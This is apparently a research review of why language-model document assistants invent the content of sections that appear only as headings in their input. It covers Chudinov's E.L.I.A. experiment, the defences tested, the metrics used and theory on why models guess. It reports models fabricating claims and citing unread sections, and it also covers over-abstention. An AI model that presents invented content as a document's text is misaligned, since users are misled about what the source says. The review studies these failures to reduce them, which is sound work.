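# Preventing fabrication when a language model sees a document's table of contents but not its text

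## What table-of-contents leakage is and how defences are measured

Table-of-contents leakage occurs when a language model's input contains the headings of a document's sections but not their text. Companies use language models to build assistants that answer questions about contracts, manuals, technical standards or internal files. When a user asks about a section that is present only as a heading, the model may invent the section's content and cite its real number. This can also happen with a public manual, so "leakage" here does not mean that a secret has escaped.

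The loaded text is the body text present in the input. An out-of-scope question is one whose answer lies in a section outside the loaded text. Fabrication is a claim that the model presents as the document's content but that the loaded text does not support. Abstention is a reply saying that the loaded text does not contain the answer.

### How headings come to cover more than the text

Most document assistants rely on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches passages from a document collection and gives them to the model to answer from. The software first splits each document into passages called chunks. The splitter in *Metadata-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Question Answering* (2025) works down a list of separators (headings, then paragraphs, sentences, words and characters) until no piece exceeds a size limit. *Retrieval Augmented Generation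 Compositionality* (2026) describes a structure-aware method, which splits documents by headings, sections, tables and code blocks instead of counting tokens, the word fragments that models process. When a user asks a question, a search component ranks the chunks, and the software puts the top few in the model's input with the question and the model's standing instructions.

A chunk is often hard to interpret outside its document. A sentence about falling revenue, for example, is of little use without the company and the year, so designers attach labels. *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds a header with company, form type, section and year to each chunk. The prompt in *Web Retrieval-Aware Chunking (W-RAC) for Efficient and Cost-Effective Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2026) has a model begin every chunk with two or three headings, from the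 document's title down to the subtopic. Some pipelines add model-written summaries, as in *Upgrade the Retriever First* (2026), where a model also writes a title, keywords and sample questions for each chunk. These labels help the search component, and they cause leakage only if the software also passes them to the model that answers. Even then, they usually reveal little beyond the supplied text, because the model sees the name of a parent section along with one passage from it.

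Outlines open a much wider gap between what a model sees listed and what it has read. Many newer assistants are agents, which call tools repeatedly and decide what to read next, so they need some overview of the document. In one configuration of *VistaTree* (2026), the first prompt lists the title, summary and page range of every terminal part of the document before the model has opened a page. *Beyond Isolated Dots* (2025) gives its agent one tool that lists all section headings and another that returns up to 8,000 characters of a section's text, and it allows at most ten rounds per task. The agent can therefore get every heading in one call, but long sections arrive cut off and much of a long document may never arrive. The tools in *RIT-RAG* (2026) mark each heading as readable or not, so the design allows for headings with no retrievable text.

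An agent can also open a section without receiving all of its text. In *DocDancer* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), the agent's reading tool passes the requested sections to a second model, which returns only the content relevant to a stated goal. If the second model omits an exception or a footnote, that detail is missing from the loaded text, even though the agent has "read" the section.

Designers keep outlines because they help with navigation, though the measured gain can be modest. In *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026) put a table of contents with line numbers at the head of every file and told the agent to use it for navigation but verify facts against the body text. Across three models, accuracy was one to four percentage points higher than with the same files without a table of contents. The sample had only 100 questions,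 so this difference of one to four questions could be due to chance.

### A worked case: how E.L.I.A. encodes true and false

Yurii Chudinov found the fault while testing his own document-navigation system, and published the experiment himself in March 2026 on HackerNoon, a technology publishing site. The test document was the specification of E.L.I.A., a formal language. According to another of his HackerNoon articles, *I made LLMs read a 500 page specification with 100 percent accuracy*, the specification runs to about 500 pages plus 200 pages of grammars, and he has kept it private and unpublished. A model therefore cannot have memorised the text during training, so any specific detail in an answer must come from the input or from general knowledge.

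The models received the full table of contents and the text of two chapters. One question was how E.L.I.A. encodes boolean (true or false) values at the binary level. The table of contents listed the relevant section, but the models did not have its text. They answered that E.L.I.A. uses the bytes 0x00 and 0x01 (zero and one). Chudinov traces this answer to the conventions of C, Java and Protobuf, a widely used data format.

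The specification's two sentences on the matter require a single canonical value representing true or false, and they do not specify any bytes. An implementer could perhaps satisfy that rule with 0x00 and 0x01, so the models' answer may describe a permitted encoding, but it is still a fabrication because it attributes to the document a detail that the document does not contain. When Claude Haiku, the weakest of the three Anthropic models tested, could fetch the section through a tool, it gave the canonical-value rule and cited section 2.1.10.6.

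Checking the fabricated answer against the table of contents would not expose it, because the table lists a section on the right subject. Asking a second model would not help much either, because several models gave the same bytes. It is unclear how many did. HackerNoon reports six models in one passage and six of eight in another, while the table of answers lists five that had the full table of contents. Whichever count is right, the agreement reflects a shared convention and is not evidence about E.L.I.A.

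### Five ways a heading becomes a claim

Chudinov sorted the fabrications into five patterns. The examples of the last three are his, the example of the first is invented here, and the boolean answer is an example of the second.

| Pattern | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Heading as claim | Restates the heading as a fact | "Immutable records" becomes "Records are immutable" |
| Heading expansion | Fills in the topic from general knowledge | A heading on boolean encoding yields 0x00 and 0x01 |
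| Subheading enumeration | Lists the subheadings as the answer | Five subheadings of section 2.7.3.5 become "the five binding forms" |
| Section interpolation | Invents a section to fill a gap in the numbering | Section 2.7.0.5 exists, and the model cites a nonexistent 2.7.0.4.1 |
| Code fabrication | Extends a naming scheme | A section G.7 on error codes yields G.7A, G.7B, G.7D and G.7F |

Some of these patterns are easier for software to catch than others. A program that compares citations with the document's real section numbers will catch 2.7.0.4.1 and G.7A, which don't exist, but it will miss the boolean answer, because that section does exist. Chudinov reports that restated and expanded headings were the most common patterns and the hardest to detect, because they read like a paraphrase of what such a section should contain.

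Listing items from headings is a borderline case. If an author names five subsections after five binding forms, a list copied from those headings may well be correct. It still counts as fabrication under the definition above, because no loaded body text supports it and the model cannot tell from a heading whether the section introduces a form, restricts it or withdraws it.

### Four families of defence

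The simplest defence is to instruct the model to abstain. The prompt in *ALDEN* (2025), for instance, lets the agent reply "The problem is not answerable", but only after it has collected all the pages that might hold evidence.

Training to abstain changes the model itself, using examples in which the right reply to an out-of-scope question is a refusal. Chudinov proposes examples that contain headings for three topics but text for only one.

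A developer can instead change what the model sees. They can remove the headings or keep only those whose text is loaded (a scoped table of contents). They can also filter out retrieved chunks that are irrelevant to the question, or use an index server, a tool that lets the model request sections by address instead of receiving text and headings in advance.

The remaining family of defences checks the answer and leaves the input unchanged. A groundedness checker, either a program or a second model, tests whether the retrieved text supports each claim.

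Chudinov states the aim of changing the input as a rule, scope(metadata) ≤ scope(content), meaning that a section's heading should be visible only if its text is loaded. The rule is hard to apply to truncated sections, because a section that a tool has cut off at 8,000 characters counts as loaded even though its second half is missing. Using an index server does not guarantee that the rule is met either, since one of the two tools in *RIT-RAG* returns a table of contents before the model has fetched any text.

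### Measuring whether a defence works

Four measures describe the outcome of a test. Two of them require a mix of out-of-scope questions and answerable ones, whose answers are in the loaded text.

- Fabrication rate: answers containing at least one fabricated claim, divided by all questions.
- Abstention rate: abstentions on out-of-scope questions, divided by all out-of-scope questions.
- Over-abstention rate: abstentions on answerable questions, divided by all answerable questions.
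- Calibration retention rate (CRR): abstentions with the full table of contents visible, divided by abstentions on the same questions without it.

Suppose that three assistants each face ten answerable and ten out-of-scope questions. The figures are invented.

| Assistant | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Out-of-scope: abstained | Out-of-scope: fabricated | Fabrication rate | Over-abstention rate |
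|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Selective | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 15% | 20% |

An assistant that always abstains has a fabrication rate of 0% and an abstention rate of 100%, but it answers no questions. Only the over-abstention rate measures this failure, so a test with only out-of-scope questions would rank the assistant first. The HackerNoon testing protocol has this gap because engineers write 10 to 20 questions that need the absent body text and no answerable ones.

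CRR isolates the effect of the headings. If the selective assistant abstains on nine out-of-scope questions without the table of contents and on seven with it, its CRR is 7 ÷ 9, or 78%. CRR does not measure how well the assistant performs without the headings. An assistant that abstains on one question in ten under both conditions has a CRR of 100%, as does the one that always abstains. The ratio is undefined for an assistant that never abstains without the headings. Reports of CRR should therefore include both raw counts.

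The fabrication rate can also be misleading because it depends on the mix of questions. If only one question in twenty is out of scope, the rate for the assistant that always answers falls from 50% to 5%, even though its behaviour has not changed. The rate also depends on whether evaluators count claims or answers. Some divide fabricated claims by all claims, so a long answer with nine supported claims and one fabricated claim scores only 10%. Evaluators who count answers would mark the whole answer as a failure.

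Chudinov's protocol assigns each claim one of four codes: grounded, fabricated but plausible, fabricated and wrong, or honest refusal (his term for abstention). A fabricated claim is plausible if it is unsupported but might be true, and wrong if it contradicts the source. For example, the claim that E.L.I.A. converts types implicitly is wrong if the specification forbids implicit conversion. His summary score is one minus the grounded share of all claims. If refusals count towards that total, as the list of codes suggests, a model that refuses every question gets the worst possible score, so the score makes sense only if refusals are left out.

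None of the four measures covers a reply to an out-of-scope question that gives accurate statements from the loaded text but does not answer the question. Such a reply contains no fabrication, but it is not an abstention either, so an evaluator has to give it its own category.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Chudinov's experiment is the only known one that tests tables of contents directly. Such a comparison keeps the loaded text and the questions the same and varies the headings, so a difference in the answers points to the headings as the cause. But the experiment covers only one document, and Chudinov built the navigation system he recommends as the remedy.

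All the other evidence concerns missing or insufficient text in general. Researchers in this area call the supplied text "sufficient context" when it contains enough to answer the question, and they study what models do when it does not. Prompt experiments vary the instructions given to a single model. They show how well a particular wording works with that model, but a later model may respond differently. Training experiments compare a model before and after it learns from examples of abstention. They can establish that abstention is learnable, but a model that abstains when it has no relevant passage may still guess when it sees a fitting heading. Experiments that remove or filter parts of the input come closest to the table-of-contents problem, although they usually vary passages rather than headings.

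Tests of groundedness checkers use claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported, and count both the fabrications a checker misses and the supported claims it rejects. The results apply fairly directly to heading-based fabrication, because a checker compares a claim with the text regardless of where the claim came from. Theory and studies of model internals address why models guess, but cannot by themselves supply a failure rate for a particular assistant. Audits of deployed assistants measure that rate on real products with realistic questions. However, an outside auditor seldom knows what the software placed in the model's input, and so usually cannot tell whether a false answer began with a stray heading, a bad search result or a misreading of the right page.

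## The direct experiment on tables of contents

Yurii Chudinov published his experiment in March 2026 as a preprint, *Structural Metadata Reconstruction Attack*, on Zenodo, which hosts research without peer review. The later of the preprint's two versions adds models and a fifth test condition. His article on HackerNoon draws on the same work. No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment or published a critique of it.

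Chudinov first saw the effect in ordinary document assistants he had set up to compare with his index server, and then tested it separately.

The specification's table of contents has roughly 1,000 to 1,300 headings, some of which use terms that Chudinov coined. He searched academic databases for ten of these terms and found no earlier use. Eighteen of the test's 20 questions require text that the models did not have, and the other two can be answered from the loaded chapters. Judging by the run counts, each model answered each question once per condition.

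### Five conditions

| Condition | Structure in the input | Text loaded in advance | Additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table of contents | All headings, with summaries | Two chapters | None |
| No summary | All headings | Two chapters | None |
| Scoped table | Headings of the loaded chapters | Two chapters | None |
| Index server | None | None | A tool that fetches sections |
| Index server plus prompt | None | None | The same tool and a grounding prompt |

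A grounding prompt is an instruction to rely on the supplied text. The scoped table is the cleanest test of whether headings cause fabrication, because it removes the headings of absent sections without changing the loaded chapters. The index server changes several things at once, since it removes the headings and the two chapters and lets the model fetch the text that answers the question.

### Abstentions with and without the extra headings

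Chudinov's main result is a count of abstentions by three Anthropic models, from the smallest (Haiku) to the largest (Opus). On HackerNoon he labels the baseline "no TOC leak", which suggests that the models saw no table of contents. The preprint describes the baseline as the scoped table, so he compared a narrow table with a full one. The exact 95% binomial intervals below were calculated for this report from his counts.

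| Model | Abstentions, scoped table | Abstentions, full table | CRR | Interval for the full-table rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 19 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 47% | 23–68% |
| Sonnet | 18 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 33% | 12–54% |
| Opus | 18 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0% | 0–17% |

These drops are unlikely to be due to chance. Even for Haiku, which had the smallest drop, at least ten questions went from abstention to an answer, and at most one went the other way. If the extra headings made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur in fewer than one in a hundred experiments. The abstention rate of zero for Opus is imprecise, because a model that abstains on one such question in six could still abstain on none of 20.

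Haiku abstained on 19 questions, but only 18 lacked an answer in the loaded text, so it over-abstained on at least one question that it could have answered. The CRR should cover only out-of-scope questions, but Chudinov gives totals for all 20. Depending on how the models responded to the two answerable questions, Haiku's true CRR lies between 39% and 53% and Sonnet's between 22% and 38%, while Opus's remains zero.

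Two answerable questions are too few to show how often a scoped table makes a model too cautious. An earlier benchmark on the same specification gives some idea of the risk. In HackerNoon's *I Made LLMs Read a 500-Page Specification With 100% Accuracy Without Fine-Tuning*, Chudinov reports that models given the whole document said they could not find the answer to 28% of the questions, although the document contained every answer. The failure rate was 53% on questions that connect distant sections. Every heading had its text in that test, so matching headings to text does not by itself make a model abstain at the right times.

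### Citations of sections the models had not read

Chudinov also counted citations of sections outside the loaded text. He found 111 with all the metadata, 89 with the table of contents only and 15 with the scoped table. Dropping the summaries removed 22 citations and narrowing the table removed another 74, a total reduction of 86%. On HackerNoon he gives a range of 86–93%, but the 93% does not follow from these totals.

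Part of this fall occurs simply because a model that cannot see a section's number has little chance of citing it. The model can still invent a claim and leave out the number, or attach the number of a section it does have. The 15 remaining citations could come from cross-references inside the loaded chapters. A raw count also includes both false claims about section 2.7.4 and harmless remarks that the answer is probably there. The abstention counts, which do not have these problems, were also better with the scoped table.

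Chudinov tested the principle of scoping in his scoped condition, which raised abstentions to 18 or 19 out of 20 for three Claude models. Oddly, he lists scoping as "Proposed" in the same article and calls the index server the only validated remedy. He may mean that he has not built scoping into a working retrieval system, where the table would have to change with every search.

### The index server and the added prompt

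The later version of the preprint reports a fabrication measure that Chudinov calls the SMRA rate, after the title's initials. He calls ordinary setups "naive" when the text and headings are in the input from the start.

| Developer | Naive conditions | Index server |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 13–28% | 1.3–5.0% |
| OpenAI | 8–19% | 0.8% |
| Google | 10–22% | 1.3–3.8% |

Across all models the rate fell from 16–18% to 2–3%, but this doesn't show how much removing the headings helped. For 18 of the questions, the model should abstain when given the full table, but should answer when given the index server, because it can then fetch the relevant section. A model that has the correct passage has less reason to guess, whatever headings it sees. Deleting the relevant section from the server and checking whether the model then abstains would separate the effect of removing the headings from the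 effect of providing the text, but none of the five conditions does this.

The rates in the table are closer to a best case than to what a first attempt on a new document would achieve. According to HackerNoon, an expert had curated seven of the server's indices by hand for this specification, and Chudinov had adjusted the system over more than a dozen runs against a fixed set of ten questions. Haiku reached 100% on his harder benchmark only after three changes to its prompt.

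Adding the grounding prompt to the index server lowered the overall fabrication rate from 3.0% to 2.2%. Chudinov calls this gain marginal, but there was little fabrication left to remove. He tested the prompt only after removing the headings, never with the full table of contents. A developer deciding whether to edit a prompt or rebuild a retrieval system would want to see that second test.

Chudinov writes on HackerNoon that "answer only from provided content" does not work as a system prompt, because Opus violated it in 100% of cases. He does not say whether the models had this instruction in every condition. If Opus also had it with the scoped table, then Opus abstained on 18 of 20 questions with the instruction in place, and the instruction failed only when the extra headings appeared. If Opus had it only with the full table, the two conditions differed in more than their headings. The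 instruction should have increased abstentions with the full table, so the harm from the headings would be larger than the counts suggest. In either case, Chudinov did not compare the full table with and without the instruction, so the experiment does not show how much the instruction helps.

### Figures that changed between versions

The first version of the preprint and the article report near-total failure with the full table of contents and no failures with the index server. The later version of the preprint reports fewer failures with the full table and some with the index server.

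| | First version and article | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Models claimed | 6 | 10 |
| Models named | 5 | 9 |
| Conditions | 4 | 5 |
| Runs claimed | 340 | 960 |
| 20 questions × claimed models × conditions | 480 | 1,000 |
| Opus, full table | 78–100% of claims fabricated | No higher than 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | No higher than 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 35% | No higher than 22% |
| Index server | 0% | 0.8–5.0% |

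The run counts do not match the design in either version. Each combination of one model and one condition should produce 20 runs, so 340 runs means 17 combinations out of a possible 24, and 960 means 48 out of 50. The counts do not match the number of models named either, since five models in four conditions would give 400 runs and nine models in five conditions would give 900. Some models may not have been tested in every condition. The article is also inconsistent about the number of models, referring in different places to six, eight and ten.

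The fall in the fabrication figures is more serious. The same three models appear in both versions and could not have improved this much between them, so the measure has probably changed. On HackerNoon, the score is the share of claims that the supplied text does not support. The later version describes it as a per-question measure that combines fabrication, source attribution and signs of uncertainty. Under that definition, an invented answer could score low if it included a hedge or a correct citation. Readers cannot convert one scale into the other, and a score of 28% does not necessarily mean that 28% of answers contained a fabrication.

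The change also undermines Chudinov's risk table for engineers. In that table, a score of 0.2 or less is low risk and a CRR below 20% is critical. On the later scale, every OpenAI model in the study would count as low risk by score, even in the naive conditions. Opus would be critical by CRR but only medium by score.

The abstention counts for the Claude models are the most reliable numbers in the study. They don't depend on how anyone weights a fabricated claim, and the two counts that the later version quotes for the full table, nine for Haiku and zero for Opus, match those in the earlier version.

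### Question types

Chudinov reports that questions about reasons and conditions ("why" and "when") caused the most fabrication, and that "what" and "how" questions caused much less. He argues that a question about reasons prompts the model to produce a plausible story, whereas a factual question lets it check whether the fact is present. The rates he gives on HackerNoon do not support this ranking.

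| Question type | Reported rate |
|---|---|
| What (factual) | 27% |
| How (procedural) | "Low" |
| How (asks how something works) | 67% |
| When | 33% |
| Why | None given |

The highest figure is for a type of "how" question. "When" questions are only six percentage points above "what" questions, and the type that supposedly causes the most trouble has no figure. The 20 questions are spread over five types, an average of four per type, and two out of three would give a rate of 67%, and one out of three a rate of 33%. The rates also can't describe Opus, which according to the same article fabricated an answer to every question.

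The wording of a question may still affect whether a model fabricates an answer. "How does E.L.I.A. encode boolean values?" presupposes that the document describes an encoding, and a model that accepts the presupposition has to make one up. A better test would ask about the same absent section in several forms, so that only the wording changes. The current rates are not a sound basis for deciding which questions an assistant can safely answer.

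### Do stronger models abstain less?

With the full table of contents in view, Haiku abstained nine times, Sonnet six times and Opus never. Chudinov calls this the "Confidence–Capability Inversion" and concludes that stronger models conceal their fabrications better. The gap between Haiku and Opus is probably not due to chance, but the gap between Haiku and Sonnet is only three questions, too small to rank them.

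The models may not rank neatly by strength either. Chudinov does not give version numbers for the Claude models in the heading experiment. In his earlier benchmark, described on HackerNoon, he used Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.6. If he used the same versions here, Sonnet was from an older generation than the other two, so the comparison mixes model size with model age.

His later data show that the inversion holds, at most, for one developer's models in one condition. The first version had tested only entry-level models from OpenAI and Google. When he added stronger ones, GPT-4o performed best overall, and Gemini 3.0 Pro performed best among Google's models. Opus, the worst model in the naive conditions, had the best record of refusals with the index server.

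Opus can abstain, and did so 18 times with the scoped table. In 2025 OpenAI ran its own hallucination tests on Anthropic's models, with tools such as web browsing restricted, and found refusal rates as high as 70%. Those tests asked for facts from memory and supplied no document. The results make it unlikely that Claude models answer everything out of habit, so the headings are the more likely trigger for the fabrication.

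Other studies of refusal find no steady decline with capability. declare-lab's *OffTopicEval* tests whether an assistant turns away questions outside its assigned job. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 95% of plainly off-topic questions and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused 8%, the reverse of Chudinov's result, in which more capable models refused less. When the off-topic questions were adapted to be harder to recognise, GPT-5 refused 63% and the smaller GPT-4o-mini refused 93%, which matches his result. The task is different from his, because recognising that a tax question does not belong in a travel assistant is easier than noticing that a relevant section is missing. The two Claude models also come from different generations.

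*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies a closer setting, giving models flawed source passages and checking whether they decline to answer. When the task involved several documents, even leading models made the right decision less than half the time. Some were overconfident and others overcautious.

*Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) measures how added structure and labels affect answers in retrieval systems, and it suggests a possible reason for Opus's behaviour. In one example, models were given contradictory passages and asked which team Peyton Manning played for in 2012. The leading model answered from what it had learned in training, while the cheaper model needed the date labels. Such knowledge helps with a famous quarterback but misleads with a private specification that breaks with convention, and a model that knows more about programming languages has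 more material to fill in under a heading. However, the study also found smaller models more inclined to defer to structure, so it offers no general support for the inversion. It tested passages broken up into structured data, not headings without text.

### Why an invented section is not a recovered one

Chudinov's results do not show that a model can recover a confidential document from its table of contents. The word "reconstruction" in the preprint's title implies that it can, and Chudinov says so in his HackerNoon article.

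In security research, reconstruction means getting the real data back. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe data reconstruction attacks as attempts to recover a model's training dataset. They note that the field has not agreed on a formal definition or a measure of success, but an attacker who produces different data has not recovered the original.

In Chudinov's examples, the models' answers differ from the E.L.I.A. specification. The specification forbids implicit type conversion, gives enumerations no default value and encodes integers at a fixed width. Models from all three developers got each of these wrong by following common practice. One of eight models expanded the coined term RIID as "Reference Identifier", although the specification defines it as a 96-bit identifier and gives no expansion. Seven of the eight described timestamps with nanosecond precision in Coordinated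 Universal Time, though the specification sets neither. Someone copying E.L.I.A. from these answers would build a fairly conventional language without the decisions that set E.L.I.A. apart.

Chudinov's scoring cannot show whether models recovered hidden content from the headings, because it puts accurate guesses about a hidden section in the same "fabricated but plausible" category as guesses that merely sound right. To measure recovery, a grader would compare each claim with the hidden section and count the matches. The grader would also need answers from models that saw the question but no headings, because some guesses would be correct without the outline. Chudinov has the full specification and could do this, but the published figures include no count of matches.

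The headings themselves can still be confidential. If a company's outline names an unannounced product and an assistant repeats that name to someone without access, the assistant has disclosed a secret. The secret was in the heading, and the text the assistant invented under it adds no true information.

Chudinov describes a further case as extraction. Gemini 2.0 Flash, given the scoped table and asked about an absent section, replied with nine rules in 1,407 tokens. The rules were all correct and the citations all real, because the model had gathered them from the loaded chapters. This is a leak if the user did not have permission to read those chapters. Either way, narrowing the table does not guarantee that the model will abstain.

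### How far the result carries

All the evidence comes from one document, the E.L.I.A. specification. E.L.I.A. deliberately departs from convention, so guesses based on convention are often wrong. In an ordinary manual, more guesses would be right by chance. These would still be fabrications, but less harmful and harder for a reader to notice. The specification's detailed headings and deep numbering also give a model more information than a contract with clauses headed "General" and "Miscellaneous" would.

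Chudinov wrote the specification, ran the tests, judged the answers and built the index server that performed best. He has also filed provisional patent applications covering the navigation method. He argues that only the specification's author could have recognised the errors, which is largely true for a private document, but it means that nobody independent checked his judgements. The risk of bias is small for abstentions, because most readers would agree on whether a reply admits that the answer is missing. It is larger for distinguishing a paraphrase from a fabrication, where a grader who knows which system produced the answer can be unintentionally biased. The preprint lists the raw answers among its companion data, so an outsider could recount the abstentions. However, the full specification remains proprietary, so nobody else can check which of the invented claims happen to be true.

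The experiment also gives little evidence of how common the problem is, because it tests what a model does with the headings of sections it has not received rather than how often RAG systems pass it such headings. Chudinov estimates on HackerNoon that more than 80% of RAG systems in use are affected, but he cites no survey of them.

The models are also no longer the latest. The nine he names are Haiku, Sonnet, Opus, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and four Gemini models from 2.0 Flash to 3.0 Pro. Anthropic has since released newer ones, including Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, both tested in *A calibration benchmark for LLM beliefs*. A newer model might abstain more often when it sees a heading without text, or it might do what Opus did. A developer can easily check by asking the current model the same questions with the full table of contents and again with a scoped one, then counting the abstentions in each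 case.

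## Theory and studies of model internals

Chudinov's abstention counts show that extra headings changed how three Claude models behaved, but not why. Two possible reasons are the way developers score models and the internal parts of a model that favour answering over abstaining. The research on these did not cover tables of contents, so applying its findings to headings is conjecture.

### Why accuracy scoring rewards guessing

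*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a language model to a student taking an exam. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. At least one answer has some chance p, above zero, of being right, so giving it earns p points on average. A student who wants the highest score should therefore never leave a blank, however small p is.

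The proof covers only what maximises a score. Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, also argue that finished models guess because developers choose data, training methods and models by their benchmark results. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. The proof assumes that every question has an answer that earns the point, so it does not apply to tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer, and a few such tests exist.

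*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the paper published in *Nature*, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made more than three times as many errors.

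A tendency to guess arises even before benchmarks come into play. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower bound on how often a pretrained model produces falsehoods, even if its training text contains none:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate measures how badly the model's probabilities separate valid statements from false ones. |V| is the number of plausible statements that are valid, and |E| is the number that are false. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the difference between two probabilities for the statements the model rates as likely, their probability under the model and their probability in the training text. A model misclassifies few spellings because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if 20% of the birthday facts in the training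 text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model cannot learn a rule in a private specification from its training text, just as it cannot learn a birthday that the text never mentioned. But the lower bound on hallucination applies to models fresh from pretraining, and Kalai and colleagues note that a system could avoid hallucination altogether by looking up a fixed set of answers and abstaining otherwise. Fabricating the text under a heading is therefore not mathematically inevitable.

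### A scoring rule that makes abstaining pay

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right exceeds the target.

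Take a target of 75% and a guess that is 40% likely to be right. A wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint lists this penalty as 2, but the formula and the *Nature* version both give 3.)

| Scoring | Expected score of the guess | Score for abstaining | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain accuracy | 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4 | 0 | Guess |
| 75% target | 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.4 | 0 | Abstain |

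A document assistant's answer should count as right only if the loaded text supports it. Suppose a heading concerns a conventional feature, and a model's guess is 90% likely to match the hidden section. With a 75% confidence target, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, so an evaluator who grades against the hidden section would give the guess an average of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points. An evaluator who grades against the loaded text would deduct 3 points. When answers are graded against the loaded text, every answer to an out-of-scope question loses points at any target above zero, however good the guess.

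When Kalai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 how much credit they would earn for abstaining, the models abstained more as the credit rose, but still answered too often. Credit for abstaining creates the same incentive as a penalty for errors. At the equivalent of 3- and 9-point penalties, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The questions tested memory and came without a document, so the size of the effect may not carry over to assistants.

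The incentive argument alone does not explain why headings matter. A model that maximised accuracy would guess with or without them, yet Opus stopped abstaining only when the extra headings appeared. The argument fits that result only if the model requires some minimum chance of being right before it answers, and the headings raise its estimate past that minimum. Nobody has measured whether headings raise the estimate in this way.

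### Parts of a model that favour answering or abstaining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the internal parts that tip a model towards answering or abstaining. They studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families. Half the test questions were unanswerable. Some of these came with no text and concerned topics such as unsolved problems. Others came with a relevant-looking passage that lacked the answer, or required several documents, one of which was missing.

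Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a score. Nguyen and colleagues compared the highest score among tokens that open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" or "Cannot", with the highest score among all other tokens. If the abstention token scored lower, they counted the model as committing to an answer. They ran this test before the model had written anything, and the result matched the full reply 97.6% of the time.

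The gap between the two scores distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance. The models therefore had some information about which questions they could answer, but often answered the unanswerable ones anyway. A LessWrong forum post, *abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable*, describes a similar split in Llama 3.1 8B between the internal signal of answerability and the tendency to abstain.

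The passages that lacked an answer are the closest match to a heading without text, because they cover the right subject but omit the needed fact. On average, the ten models made false commitments (answered unanswerable questions) on 39% of these questions, compared with 10% of the multi-document questions that were missing a supporting document. A relevant-looking passage may encourage answering, but the difference could also reflect the models' greater caution on multi-document questions in general. They abstained on 42% of the answerable multi-document questions, compared with 22% of the answerable single-passage ones.

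To locate the parts responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to selected components of each model. These were attention heads, which move information between words, and larger blocks that process each word position separately. They trained the gates to favour answering on answerable questions and abstaining on the others. They then repeated the training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close them all. The components whose gates resisted the pressure made up the circuit, a median of 5.2% of all components. Those that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers of the model. Those that promote abstention acted later and often failed to outweigh the earlier push towards answering.

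### Steering the circuit as a defence

Nguyen and colleagues then tripled the output of the abstention-promoting components.

| Model | False commitments before | False commitments after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 38.0% | 14.7% |
| Phi-4 mini | 35.1% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 27.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 43.3% | 40.9% |
| Average of all ten | 29.6% | 19.7% |

The intervention barely helped the two Gemma models. It also raised the average rate of false abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. With equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the share of wrong decisions went from 30.8% to 30.6%, so the models abstained more often without getting better at distinguishing the two kinds of question.

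When the researchers multiplied the components' output by 100 or 1,000, eight of the ten models returned to roughly their original rate of false commitments, and only the Gemma models improved further. Removing the components that promote answering made matters worse, flipping 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Those components also help the model distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

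Reading the circuit worked better than steering it. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on the circuit's activity to decide whether the model should answer. The classifier raised the share of correct decisions by 12.2 percentage points and cut false abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. Most of the gain came from questions with no supplied text, where it averaged about 22 points. It was only 7 to 8 points on the two question sets that supplied text, which are closer to a document assistant's task. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies that use a model through an online service normally lack.

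### Familiar names and the default refusal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced internal mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to an online review of the paper, one circuit makes the model decline to answer by default, as if the subject were unfamiliar. Features that respond to known entities, such as Michael Jordan, suppress this refusal. The reviewer suggests that a name like Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, could be familiar enough to suppress the refusal even if the model lacks the fact that the user wants.

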